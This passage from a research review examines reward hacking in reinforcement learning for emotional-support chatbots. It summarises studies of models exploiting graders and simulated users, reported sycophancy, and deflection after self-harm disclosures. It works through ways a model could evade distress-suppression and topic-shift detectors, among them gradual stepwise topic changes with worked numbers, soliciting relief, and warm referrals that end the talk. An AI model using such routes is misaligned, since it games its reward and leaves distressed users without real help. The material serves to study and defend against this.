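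These findings suggest that a chatbot could easily discover a deflection that starts with a sympathetic sentence. Good replies to distressed users often acknowledge the feeling first, so training would reinforce sympathetic openings early, whatever came after them. Moving a user off a subject over several turns is harder than adding a blessing, but probably not hard for current models, which are far more capable than Qwen3-4B. However, this is an inference from six runs in which the model learned to exploit a deliberately planted bias. In the other two runs it never learned to do so, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

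### An experiment with a weak and a strong grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied the weaknesses that graders already have. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. A grader decided whether a reply met each criterion, and the reward was the share of criteria met, weighted by importance.

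The experiment compared training with two graders, keeping everything else the same. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI. A reference panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the replies, but its grades were not used in training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both subjects.

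Reward can rise both because a model improves and because it exploits the grader's mistakes. To separate these effects, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model on 300 questions per subject after every 25 training steps and identified the criteria for which it had just started to earn credit. They then calculated the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
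|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, nearly two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that the panel thought the model had not met. The weak grader's reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, this model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the model trained with the strong grader kept its gains. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters rather than the 7 billion used in the main runs, the share of new credit going to unmet criteria also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

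The rejection figures are probably conservative, because a single dissenting panel member was enough to exclude a case. But the panel members are language models and may share some of the graders' mistakes, although they agree with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

The study sorted the 53,447 cases of wrongly awarded credit into three main types. The last column of the table gives possible equivalents in support conversations, but the study did not test these equivalents.

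| Type of failure | Share of cases | What the grader did | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Accepted a reply that met only some parts of a criterion | The criterion is "acknowledges the fear and helps with it", and the grader accepts the acknowledgement alone |
| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Gave credit for something the reply never stated | The user writes "I'll manage", and the grader assumes there is a plan |
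| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | Accepted a related idea or the right general topic | The grader counts tips for sleeping as help with guilt about a missed call |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly identical and barely changed during training or between subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty in checking criteria rather than the weaknesses of a particular model. If so, a developer who adds a second detector to fix the first may find that it repeats many of the same mistakes.

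Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that takes fewer resources than the panel. They showed the trained model the rubric, collected the answers it wrote, and measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without the rubric. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the reward from the weak grader kept rising until the end or nearly so. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training. But its standard is answers written to the rubric, so it would probably not reveal a quality that the rubric leaves out.

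### What better grading does not repair

Training with even the strong grader made the model worse in important ways. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of medical questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when judging without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

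The rubrics are the likely cause. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to criteria for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its performance on the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers did not test whether training on a more balanced rubric would have prevented this, so the evidence for the cause is correlational.

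With better grading, overall quality on medical questions fell less than half as much as it did with the weak grader. But even a grader that applied its rubric perfectly would still reward incomplete answers if the rubric left things out.

A detector for suppressed distress can be accurate and still miss evasion. Even if a topic-shift detector never misidentified the topic, a chatbot could talk about a father's illness for an hour without helping his daughter understand what the doctor told her. If the calm score also stayed high, the reward would not penalise this.

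Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a general result of this kind, based on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) on employees whose employers can measure only part of their job. They treat a model as if it divided a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. The qualities covered by the reward get extra weight, which draws effort away from the rest. The uncovered qualities never get more effort than the developer would choose, and they generally get less.

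Suppose a developer values a soothing tone and practical help equally, but the reward covers only tone. If the model's behaviour depends half on the reward and half on the developer's real aims, tone has a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while help has a weight of 0.5 because it counts only through the developer's aims. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the developer would want effort split equally, but the model spends 80% of it on tone.

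The proof assumes that effort put into one quality doesn't improve any other. That may be too pessimistic about support conversations, where asking what the doctor said can both comfort and help someone.

### When a scoring rule can favour real effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, drop this assumption. Their agent divides a limited amount of effort among several activities, each of which can improve more than one measurable feature. The evaluator sees only the features and chooses a rule that turns them into a score. They ask when some rule can make the agent choose the activity the evaluator wants.

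Their main example is a student with a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark. An hour of preparing to cheat on the test adds 3 points to the test mark alone, and an hour of copying homework answers from the internet adds 3 points to the homework mark alone. If only the test counts, cheating is the better use of an hour. But if the teacher gives the two marks equal weight, an hour of studying raises the grade by 2 points and an hour of either kind of cheating raises it by 1.5. (Studying is the best choice for any weight on the test between one third and two thirds, if points simply add up.)

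So studying can be the better choice even though cheating raises each mark faster. To match an hour of studying, the student would need 80 minutes: 40 of cheating on the test and 40 of copying homework. If studying added only 1 point to each mark, the student could match it with 20 minutes of each and use the remaining 20 minutes of the hour to raise the grade further. Studying would then never be the best choice, however the two marks were weighted.

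Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this comparison settles the matter in general. Take one unit of the desired activity, and find the smallest amount of effort, spent on any mixture of activities, that would do at least as well on every feature. If it is less than one unit, no rule can make the agent choose the desired activity, provided that the rule never gives a lower score for better features and always rewards improvement in at least one of them. If it is exactly one unit, such a rule exists, and a weighted sum of the features is enough. (It can't be more than one unit, because the agent can always use the desired activity itself.)

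In the penalty example, the features are calmness and passing the detector, and one conversation is one unit of effort. Engagement scores 0.60 for calmness and passes 95% of the time. Smoothed deflection scores 0.75 and passes 90% of the time. To match engagement's passes, the chatbot would need 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, smoothly deflecting conversations for every engaging one. Evasion therefore cannot replace engagement with less effort, so a suitable rule exists, namely the weighted sum with a penalty weight above 3.

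If the detector flagged only 4% of smoothly deflecting conversations, they would pass 96% of the time, compared with 95% for engaging ones, and they would also be calmer. No rule that rewards calmness and passing could then make engagement the best choice, even with a heavier penalty, a threshold or a more complicated formula. If the detector flagged exactly 5% of deflecting conversations, engagement could at best tie, and only if the rule gave no credit for the extra calmness.

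Adding a second detector can make engagement the highest-scoring response overall, even if an evasive style beats it on each detector. Suppose one evasive style scores 0.9 on the first detector and 0.2 on the second, another scores 0.2 and 0.9, and engagement scores 0.7 on both, where a higher score means fewer signs of distress suppression. With equal weights, engagement averages 0.70 and each evasive style averages 0.55. But an evasive style that scored 0.75 on both detectors would beat engagement under any weighting. A developer should therefore check whether any single way of avoiding the user's trouble scores well on every detector.

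To apply the theorem to a chatbot, developers would need information they rarely have. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how every activity affects every feature. A developer would need to know the calm score and flag rate of every evasive style, including those the model has not produced yet.

Keeping the detector secret would probably not help much. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that secrecy is a robust defence even with people, who can infer the rule from past decisions. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends their approach to agents who don't fully know the rule. A model in training doesn't need to know the rule either, because every reward gives it some information about what the detector flags.

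A reward that covers several conversations could favour engagement over evasion. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes a version of its model with several rounds, in which real improvement carries over between rounds but gaming does not. This lets the evaluator encourage a wider range of good behaviour. Similarly, a user who has learned what to ask the doctor might arrive calmer the following week, while a user whom the chatbot merely distracted would still have the same worry. The longer reward would help only if the distracted user returned and mentioned the worry again.

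Finally, the theorem describes an agent that always finds its best response, but reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model will find it. A badly chosen weight may do no harm if the model never happens to write a smoothed deflection. Conversely, even when the weight makes engagement the most rewarding style, the model may settle on another because it rarely engaged with users' troubles to begin with.

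## What dialogue models have learned from emotion and empathy rewards

Since 2025, several research groups have trained dialogue models on scores for a simulated user's mood or for the empathy of a reply. None added a suppression detector to the reward. Their experiments still show what models learn from the kind of score such a detector would have to correct, and how models exploit the language models that do the scoring.

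### RLVER: a simulated user's mood as the reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to comfort simulated users. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users. For each conversation it received a character with a personality, a backstory and a hidden intention, such as wanting advice or wanting praise. A training conversation went as follows:

1. The simulated user describes a problem.
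2. The model in training replies.
3. DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how the reply would affect this character, then raises or lowers an emotion score between 0 and 100.
4. DeepSeek-V3 writes the character's next message to fit the new score.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the conversation reaches a turn limit or the score falls to 0. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward.

This reward has an advantage over a score for how calm the messages sound. A simulated user could write "ok, thanks" while the emotion score stayed at 20, so suppression would earn very little reward. This depends on DeepSeek-V3 detecting that the character still feels bad. Wang, Ma and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because each change in the score comes with written reasoning. However, a program can't check the score as it would a maths answer, because there is no correct answer for a fictional character's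 mood.

On a benchmark with the same kind of simulated user and 100 new scenarios, the best version of the model scored 79.2, up from 13.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top model on the benchmark at the time, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Scores for maths and instruction-following fell by less than two points.

That version wrote out its reasoning before every reply. Without that step, the same training reached only 61.7. Wang, Ma and colleagues report that models trained without it tended to settle on safe, generic replies, such as "I'm here for you" or "You're not alone". They don't say how often this happened, and a judge model rated the 61.7 version highest for practical solutions (3.77 out of 5), so generic reassurance was probably only one of several habits.

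Praise and expressions of deep empathy also became more common in the replies during training, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. The researchers see this as a move towards genuine empathy and describe advice and analysis as "low-effort shortcuts". That may be right for some users, since advice can come too early. But the woman whose father was in hospital needed help with three questions for the doctor, and a model that had learned to praise and empathise might not have given her that help.

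The study's scores came from simulated users, judge models and automatic tests, and it did not measure any real user's outcome. Wang, Ma and colleagues point out that the emotion score correlates with a psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy, but neither shows whether someone's distress has been resolved.

### EIBench: a reward for every turn

A reward based on the final mood gives the same credit to every reply in a conversation, including any that made things worse. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, added a reward for each turn. Their simulated user, played by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, has two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship, which covers trust and willingness to engage. The final reward depends on how far both scores have moved towards a realistic good outcome or towards a breakdown. Each reply also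 earns

turn reward = (fall in negative emotion + rise in relationship score) / 200

The training procedure subtracts the conversation's average turn reward from each reply's reward, multiplies the difference by 15, and adds the result to the advantage that all replies in the conversation share. If three replies earn 0.04, 0 and 0.02, the average is 0.02 and the adjustments are +0.3, −0.3 and 0. The adjustments sum to zero, so they shift credit between replies without changing the conversation's total credit.

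With this method, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale from −100 to +100. Without the turn rewards it reached only −4.9. In the scenarios about supporting a distressed user, it went from −43.3 to +43.5. (Other scenarios involved resisting pressure from the user, repairing trust and building rapport.)

Turn rewards could discourage honest engagement, though this is an inference. Asking someone what frightens them most may upset them before it helps. If the question raised negative emotion by 4 points and the relationship score by 2, its turn reward would be −0.01. A change of subject that lowered negative emotion by 2 points would earn +0.01. If the conversation ended well, both replies would share in the reward for that outcome, but the change of subject would still earn more overall.

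The simulated user's instructions partly guard against this. They tell Qwen3-Max not to accept apologies or solutions too quickly, and to give less credit when the model repeats a strategy. When the user is very upset, only concrete content about the user's situation should reduce the negative emotion. Blatant deflection would probably score badly under these rules, but a gradual change of subject that kept mentioning details of the user's situation might score better.

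### Rewards that follow the user's needs

Someone who is very upset may need soothing first and help with the problem later. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores both the simulated user's emotional state and their cognitive state, meaning how they understand their situation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* uses changing empathy criteria for a similar purpose.

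To score a reply, Bo and colleagues simulate up to three turns of conversation and measure the improvement in each state:

reward = s × emotional improvement + (1 − s) × cognitive improvement

The weight on soothing, s, depends on the user's arousal, or how agitated they are. It is high when arousal is very high or very low, and falls to 0 at the level in between where that particular user is most open to guidance. If one state improves while the other gets worse, both weights become 0.5.

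Suppose s is 0.9 because the user is agitated. A reply that improves the emotional state by 10 points and worsens the cognitive state by 4 would earn 8.6 with the usual weights, but earns 3 with equal weights. The rule reduces the reward for harmful comfort but does not eliminate it. A distraction that improves the emotional state by 10 and leaves the cognitive state unchanged keeps the usual weights and earns 9.

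The same distraction would earn almost nothing once the user had calmed down enough to be open to guidance. But a user who has given up on getting help may seem flat rather than agitated. If the simulation assigned that user very low arousal, s would rise again, and the reward would favour more soothing just when the user had stopped mentioning the problem. The formula implies this, but whether it happens in practice depends on how the simulation models withdrawal.

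Bo and colleagues also tested RLVER in their simulation. It raised the emotional score from 61.1 to 74.0 but the cognitive score only from 56.7 to 59.8, which fits the concern that rewarding mood improves mood more than understanding. Their own method reached 88.9 and 69.3, but it had the advantage of being trained in the simulation used for the test. When they rated the replies for overall supportive skill on a five-point scale, the two methods were nearly equal, at 2.74 for theirs and 2.70 for RLVER.

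### Higher scores and stranger replies

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot with 32 billion parameters on two rewards, one for empathy and one for sounding human. At first, a general-purpose language model judged whether each reply sounded human. That reward kept rising while the replies became strange. The researchers collected these replies and tested several judges on them, including two they had trained themselves.

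| Judge | Correct on ordinary test replies | Correct on the strange replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge that reads only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge that reads the whole conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

When the researchers used the judge that read only the reply as the reward, the chatbot learned to sound natural but stopped making sense in context. The judge that read the whole conversation worked better in training, even though it had looked like the weaker choice after missing most of the strange replies in the test. Testing a suppression detector on a collection of known evasions could mislead a developer in the same way, because the collection contains only what earlier models happened to discover.

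Something similar happened with the empathy reward. A judge that gave each reply a numerical score was right on 98.0% of test comparisons, against 93.3% for a judge that reasoned in words before choosing between two replies. But in training, the numerical judge gave long replies such high scores that the chatbot soon wrote up to the maximum length, which didn't happen with the reasoning judge.

Zhang and colleagues also rewarded a reply only if it beat a fairly good reference reply, and replaced graded rewards with yes-or-no ones. Both changes delayed the model's exploitation of the numerical judge. Comparing replies with a reference moved when exploitation began from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, but did not prevent it.

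The finished chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated support scenarios, compared with none for the model it started from. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged these scenarios and had also written the reference replies for training, so any flaw in its standard for good support could have raised both the reward and the test result.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, from January 2026, gives a more detailed list of habits that please a judge. The study trained a very small model, with 3 billion parameters, to predict the next line in everyday conversations between people. A judge compared each prediction with the real line for similarity of meaning and completeness. The model learned to:

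- write very long replies
- reaffirm details of the conversation without need
- ask needless clarifying questions
- offer several alternative replies in brackets
- repeat recent lines word for word.

The judge's score rose throughout training, but people who compared 100 of the trained model's lines with the real ones never preferred the model's. The untrained model had won 36.5% of such comparisons. When the model reasoned before replying, the judge's score was higher (about 1.8 out of 2 instead of 1.4), but the model became much worse at predicting what people really said. In RLVER, by contrast, reasoning improved the results. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason, but RLVER measured success with the same kind of score it trained on, so it was less likely to detect exploitation.

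This model's task was not emotional support, so its habits are only suggestive evidence about models that provide it. Still, repeated affirmation and clarifying questions also look like attentive listening in a transcript, and repeating a user's words would satisfy the embedding version of a topic-shift detector. These tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, but the model was not trained against that judge, so it could not learn what the judge would miss.

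### Side effects of an empathy reward

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for empathy and reported what happened to its other abilities. The model read one message from a user, wrote a short analysis of the user's feelings, and then replied. A judge model scored the analysis for accuracy and the reply for warmth and for meeting the user's unspoken need. The reward combined these scores using a method called PERM and added smaller terms for length and general quality.

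| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling replies, out of 5 | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 35% | 29% |
| Statements consistent with the model's own beliefs under pressure | 26% | 20% |
| Resistance to agreeing with the user | 3.6% | 3.1% |

The last row shows sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model was extremely sycophantic before training and remained so even as it became more empathetic. This matters because distressed users sometimes need a model to disagree with them, such as when they blame themselves unfairly or have misunderstood a diagnosis.

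Shi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because it covers one model and one training run. The drop in belief honesty amounts to seven or eight of 125 test items and could be due to chance. The drop in factual recall, about 30 of 500 questions, is less likely to be. But the empathy reward may not have caused either drop, because the experiment had no control model trained without making its replies warmer. In separate experiments, the researchers trained models to imitate ordinary chatbot conversations without added warmth, and reliability fell about as much as with warm replies, or more.

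### Can varied simulated users prevent gaming?

Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that their simulated users limit reward gaming in two ways. First, the users vary in personality and intention, so a trick that works on one type shouldn't work on all. Second, the emotion score changes consistently and for stated reasons, whereas a learned scoring model is opaque. The researchers also show that the trained models did not earn higher scores merely by writing more.

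The argument about variety is plausible, because a model could ignore practical problems if every simulated user wanted comfort. In RLVER, 58 of the 500 training users wanted advice that would help, and 66 wanted a critical analysis of what had gone wrong. But RLVER did not include a comparison model trained on less varied users, so it does not show that variety reduced gaming. The finding about length rules out only one form of gaming.

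Varying the users also does little to correct mistakes they all share. One language model played all 500 characters, so if it overestimates how much people like praise, most of the characters will too. Consistency may even make this worse, because consistent errors don't cancel out as noise does. Some users' intentions also invite sycophancy, since 66 users wanted to hear that they were not at fault and another 57 wanted sincere praise for what they had done.

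EIBench provides a partial test, because Zhu and colleagues also scored their trained models with a second simulated user, played by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 44.8 points with the simulated user from training and 40.3 with the new one, so most of its improvement carried over. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 25.3 and 13.1, so only about half of its improvement carried over. In scenarios about supporting distressed users, the smaller model's score depended especially heavily on which simulated user was used. Both models that played the simulated user also did better under their own scoring. Qwen3-Max ranked third of 15 under its own scoring and eleventh under DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

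In 4,416 comparisons for EIBench, human annotators played the role of a user with two chatbots and chose the better one. Their ranking of the 15 models correlated fairly well with the simulated users' rankings (0.82 and 0.70). But the comparisons did not include the models trained on the EIBench reward, so they don't show whether the score stays reliable once a model has trained on it.

Making the simulated users harder to please made training less effective in an experiment by Wang, Ma and colleagues. The original users sometimes responded well to general encouragement, while the demanding ones hid their intentions and improved only if the model addressed those intentions directly. The model trained with demanding users scored 66.4 on the ordinary benchmark, compared with 79.2 for the one trained with the original users. It also did worse on a benchmark made up of demanding users (44.7 against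 59.6). The researchers suggest that a weak model gets too little useful feedback from users who rarely improve. A more capable model might cope better.

Zhang and colleagues criticise simulations in which one model both plays the user and scores the conversation, as in RLVER and EIBench. In their own tests, they withheld the scoring criteria from the model playing the user and required a separate judge to cite evidence of progress or harm before giving a score. This should make simulated users less likely to be unrealistically easy to comfort. However, they used this setup to test their chatbot, not to train it.

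### Which evasions each reward might favour

A model could keep suppressing distress and still pass the detectors in at least three ways. It could change the subject gradually (smoothed deflection), draw long, emotional messages out of users without helping them work through their problems (*displayed disclosure*), or word its replies to invite users to say they feel better (*solicited relief*). None of these experiments tested for these behaviors, so the table is an inference from how each reward works.

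| Reward | Route it might favour | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Final mood, as in RLVER | Solicited relief; displayed disclosure with users who want to vent | A character who has just written "I feel better" will probably get a higher emotion score, and 63 of the 500 users wanted someone to listen to an emotional outpouring |
| Change in each turn, as in EIBench | Smoothed deflection | Each small fall in negative emotion earns credit at once |
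| Changing needs, as in Bo and colleagues | Smoothed deflection while the user is agitated or flat; solicited relief at other times | Soothing has most of the weight at both extremes, and a prompted "I see it differently now" could pass for cognitive improvement |
| Comparison with a reference reply, as in Echo-N1 | The first step of a smoothed deflection | The judge never learns how the user responds to the reply |
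| Empathy of a single reply, as in Shi and colleagues | Warm replies with little help; none of the three routes in full | Training stops after one reply, so the model has no chance to learn a strategy that takes several turns |

The rewards based on simulated users are riskier because they cover whole conversations, which gives a model the chance to learn these strategies. They are also the only rewards in the table that could penalise suppression directly, provided the simulated user can fall silent and still have a low emotion score.

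## Smoothing deflections to pass a topic-shift detector

A topic-shift detector that compares each reply with the user's latest message can only catch a change of subject within a single reply. People often change the subject more gradually, by connecting each remark to the one before it. A chatbot that learned to do the same could lead a user far from what was distressing them while every reply scored well.

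### How people leave a trouble behind

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk in close detail, call this gradual movement a *stepwise transition*. Gail Jefferson examined how people use it to get away from talk about a trouble in *On stepwise transition from talk about a trouble to inappropriately next-positioned matters* (1985). Yang, in a thesis on how people manage topics, summarises Jefferson's account in five steps:

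1. The person with the trouble sums it up.
2. The same person mentions a side matter.
3. The listener takes up the side matter, which establishes it as the topic.
4. The listener makes a remark that still fits the side matter but could also start something new.
5. The conversation moves to the new topic, which in Jefferson's cases was an enjoyable time.

Yang finds much the same steps in talk about other things. In one phone call, a mother and her daughter Lesley get from a hailstorm to an early-morning journey without either of them closing one topic and opening another. The mother describes the hailstorm and calls the weather terrible for the time of year. Lesley remarks that the flowers aren't coming out, and they compare daffodils and crocuses. Lesley has pruned her roses and run out of manure, but Mark is coming home the next day and may mix her some more. Her mother asks when he will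 arrive, and they soon agree that three in the morning is an awful time to get up for a journey.

The sociologist Harvey Sacks, whom Yang quotes, thought the best way to change topics was step by step, and Yang adds that this lets people leave a delicate subject without an abrupt break. But gradual movement also makes it unclear what a stretch of talk is about, as Schegloff points out in *The organization of sequences as a source of coherence in talk-in-interaction*. A language model acting as judge would have the same difficulty. Under the *Def-DTS* labels, developing a topic into a related sub-topic is not a shift, so each step from hail to flowers to manure might pass.

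In Jefferson's pattern, the person with the trouble takes the first step away from discussing it. A deflecting chatbot would take that step itself, or ask a question that leads the user to take it.

### Four small steps away from a missed call

The grieving user opens with the same message as before. This time the chatbot replies that losing a father is very hard and that regrets like the one about that call often feel worse at night. It asks what the nights are like. The user writes that they lie awake until about three. The chatbot sympathises and asks how they spend the hour before bed, and the user answers that they mostly watch television. The chatbot asks whether they watch anything relaxing, and the user replies, "Whatever's on. I used to like comedies." The chatbot recommends a comedy series, and the user writes "ok, thanks".

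The openly deflecting chatbot also recommended a comedy series, but it led up to the recommendation by asking about summer plans. Here every reply responds to something the user has just written, but only the first mentions the missed call.

The topic-shift score is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it stays close to zero for small angles. A chatbot could turn the topic 25 degrees from the user's latest message with each reply, always in the same direction. If the user follows to the new position each time, each reply scores 1 − cos 25°, or about 0.09. After four replies the topic has turned 100 degrees, and its distance from the first disclosure is 1 − cos 100°, or about 1.17.

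| Reply | Subject | Shift from the user's latest message | Distance from the first disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regret at night | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | The hour before bed | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 3 | What to watch | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| 4 | A comedy series | 0.09 | 1.17 |

The four turn-to-turn scores add up to only 0.37 because, for small angles, the score grows roughly with the square of the angle. Covering the same 100 degrees in eight steps instead of four would cut each score to about a quarter of its size. In practice, a chatbot wouldn't need such small steps. With a cut-off of 0.70, a single reply could turn the topic by 72 degrees without being flagged, and two replies of 50 degrees, each scoring 0.36, would reach the comedy series.

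This calculation is close to a worst case for the detector. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so successive replies might turn in different directions. If each one turned at right angles to all the turns before it, the distance after four replies would be only 0.33, and it would take 13 replies to pass 0.70. The user may also keep returning to the original trouble. If every message from the user came halfway back to it, the distance would never exceed 0.36, however many replies the chatbot sent. Real scores are also much noisier. In the comparison of forum replies by Kim and colleagues, ordinary replies averaged between 0.5 and 0.6, so a steady 0.09 is unrealistic, and real embeddings seldom give scores far above 1. The calculation shows only that limiting each step does not limit the total distance.

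Smoothing mainly helps a model evade the topic-shift detector. The disclosure-depth detector might still flag this conversation, because the user's later messages are about bedtime and television.

### Deflections that stay on the subject

A chatbot can also deflect without leaving the subject. The simplest way is to acknowledge the user's trouble and then ask about something else. In the earlier three-entry embedding, the user's message was (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a question about summer plans, (0, 0, 1), scored 1. If the chatbot restates the user's message before asking the same question, the reply's embedding is roughly the sum of the two, (0.8, 0.6, 1). This reply scores 0.29, well below the cut-off, but the user will probably still answer the question about the summer because it comes last.

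The acknowledgement itself can help close the topic. Yang reviews research on how people bring topics to a close, and one common method is to sum up with a stock phrase. A listener who remarks that someone "had a good innings" is responding to the death, but also moving away from its details and making it easy to change the subject. "Grief has no timetable" could do the same in a chatbot's reply. A detector that checks only whether the reply concerns grief would classify it as engagement.

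Advice can also deflect if it comes too early. Jefferson and Lee (1981), in *The rejection of advice*, suggested that people talking about a trouble often reject advice because two kinds of conversation conflict, one for telling someone about a trouble and one for getting a service. Holmes, Toerien and Jackson (2017), in *The interactional bind of "Just [do X]"*, explain that advice shifts attention from the person to a problem to be solved.

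Holmes and colleagues analyse a phone call in which Katharine tells her friend Jenny that she did very badly in a law-school entrance test. Jenny asks whether Dave has had his score back, and then whether Katharine will retake the test. Katharine doesn't want to, and says she was hysterical when she got the result. Jenny asks why she doesn't try again and later suggests that she "just" study differently. The researchers say "just" makes the solution look easy, which implies that the trouble is small and that Katharine should have managed it herself. Jenny does ask whether Katharine was crying, but otherwise she responds to the test rather than the distress, so nearly everything she says would be close to Katharine's words in an embedding.

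Advice isn't always a deflection. The chatbot that helped the woman draft questions for her father's doctor had first asked what frightened her most. If it had answered her first message with five tips for talking to doctors, the topic-shift score might have been just as good, but her shame about asking again wouldn't have come up.

A third possibility is a warm referral that ends the conversation. The chatbot might write that grief like this deserves proper support, give the number of a bereavement service and wish the user a peaceful night. The whole reply is about the bereavement, and if the user leaves, there are no later replies to score. Adding "would you like to tell me about the call in the meantime?" to the same referral would keep the conversation open.

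### Deflection in models without this training

Researchers have observed several of these behaviours in existing models. None of the models described below is known to have been trained against a topic-shift detector, so their behaviour is not evidence of evasion. The behaviour is still relevant because training can only reinforce replies that a model already produces at least occasionally.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, interview two simulated psychiatric patients five times each, and compared the results with interviews by six clinicians. Each patient had a safety concern, such as a risk of self-harm, and would disclose self-harm only when asked directly and carefully. In six of the ten interviews, GPT-4o changed the topic after a disclosure without acknowledging it. In another,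 it acknowledged the disclosure and then changed the topic. In the remaining three, it asked about earlier episodes but not current risk, asked about the means of self-harm, and never asked a safety question, respectively.

In an exchange the researchers reproduce, GPT-4o asks about thoughts of self-harm or of life not being worth living. The patient answers "not really", but admits to getting tired of everything sometimes. GPT-4o then asks about concentration. When the same patient gives a clinician a similar answer, the clinician spends six turns on it, asking about the patient's outlook, hopelessness and passive thoughts of death, and repeating a question when the patient finds it hard to explain. A topic-shift detector might miss the difference, because poor concentration is a symptom of depression and a question about it belongs in the same interview.

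GPT-4o did better than the clinicians on some measures. It elicited 88% of the relevant facts about the patients, compared with their 39%, and identified a safety concern in nine of ten runs, compared with three of six. But it obtained useful detail about the concern in only three of those nine runs, while the clinicians did so in two of their three. This may be because GPT-4o was working through a list of topics, and staying with a difficult answer would have used up some of its limited messages. The samples are very small, and a newer model might behave differently.

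A second evaluation found that a model can withdraw without changing the subject. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each message introduced one new risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or a past attempt, and each conversation was meant to cover seven. The therapists then labelled the 829 replies.

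Nearly every reply expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. Only 14% invited the client to say more about the concern, and by the seventh message such an invitation was about 16% as likely as after the first. Meanwhile, the odds that the model explicitly named the risk rose by about 62% every two turns. A late reply would therefore typically be warm and on topic but give the client no reason to continue. Neither an embedding comparison nor a judge that checks for sympathy would detect much wrong with it.

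The number of risk factors always rose with the length of the conversation, so the study can't show which of the two reduced the invitations. It also tested only one model. The clients kept to their scripts whatever the model wrote, so the study did not measure whether a real person would have stopped talking.

Current chatbots seem better at offering to keep talking. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, the October 2026 audit, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down up to ten referrals to outside help, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot made a referral at the start, but Claude Opus 5.5 usually stopped recommending outside help at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. All but the three most persistent chatbots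 offered to keep talking in at least 82% of their replies during the refusal phase.

However, a chatbot can offer to keep talking without addressing what the user has said. The scripted refusals included reasons, such as that nobody would understand. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2%) asked what stood in the way. Repeating a referral keeps to the subject of getting help but ignores the user's reason for declining it. After the user changed the subject to medieval history, 54% of conversations included another referral. These figures don't measure deflection by the chatbots, because the user made the change.

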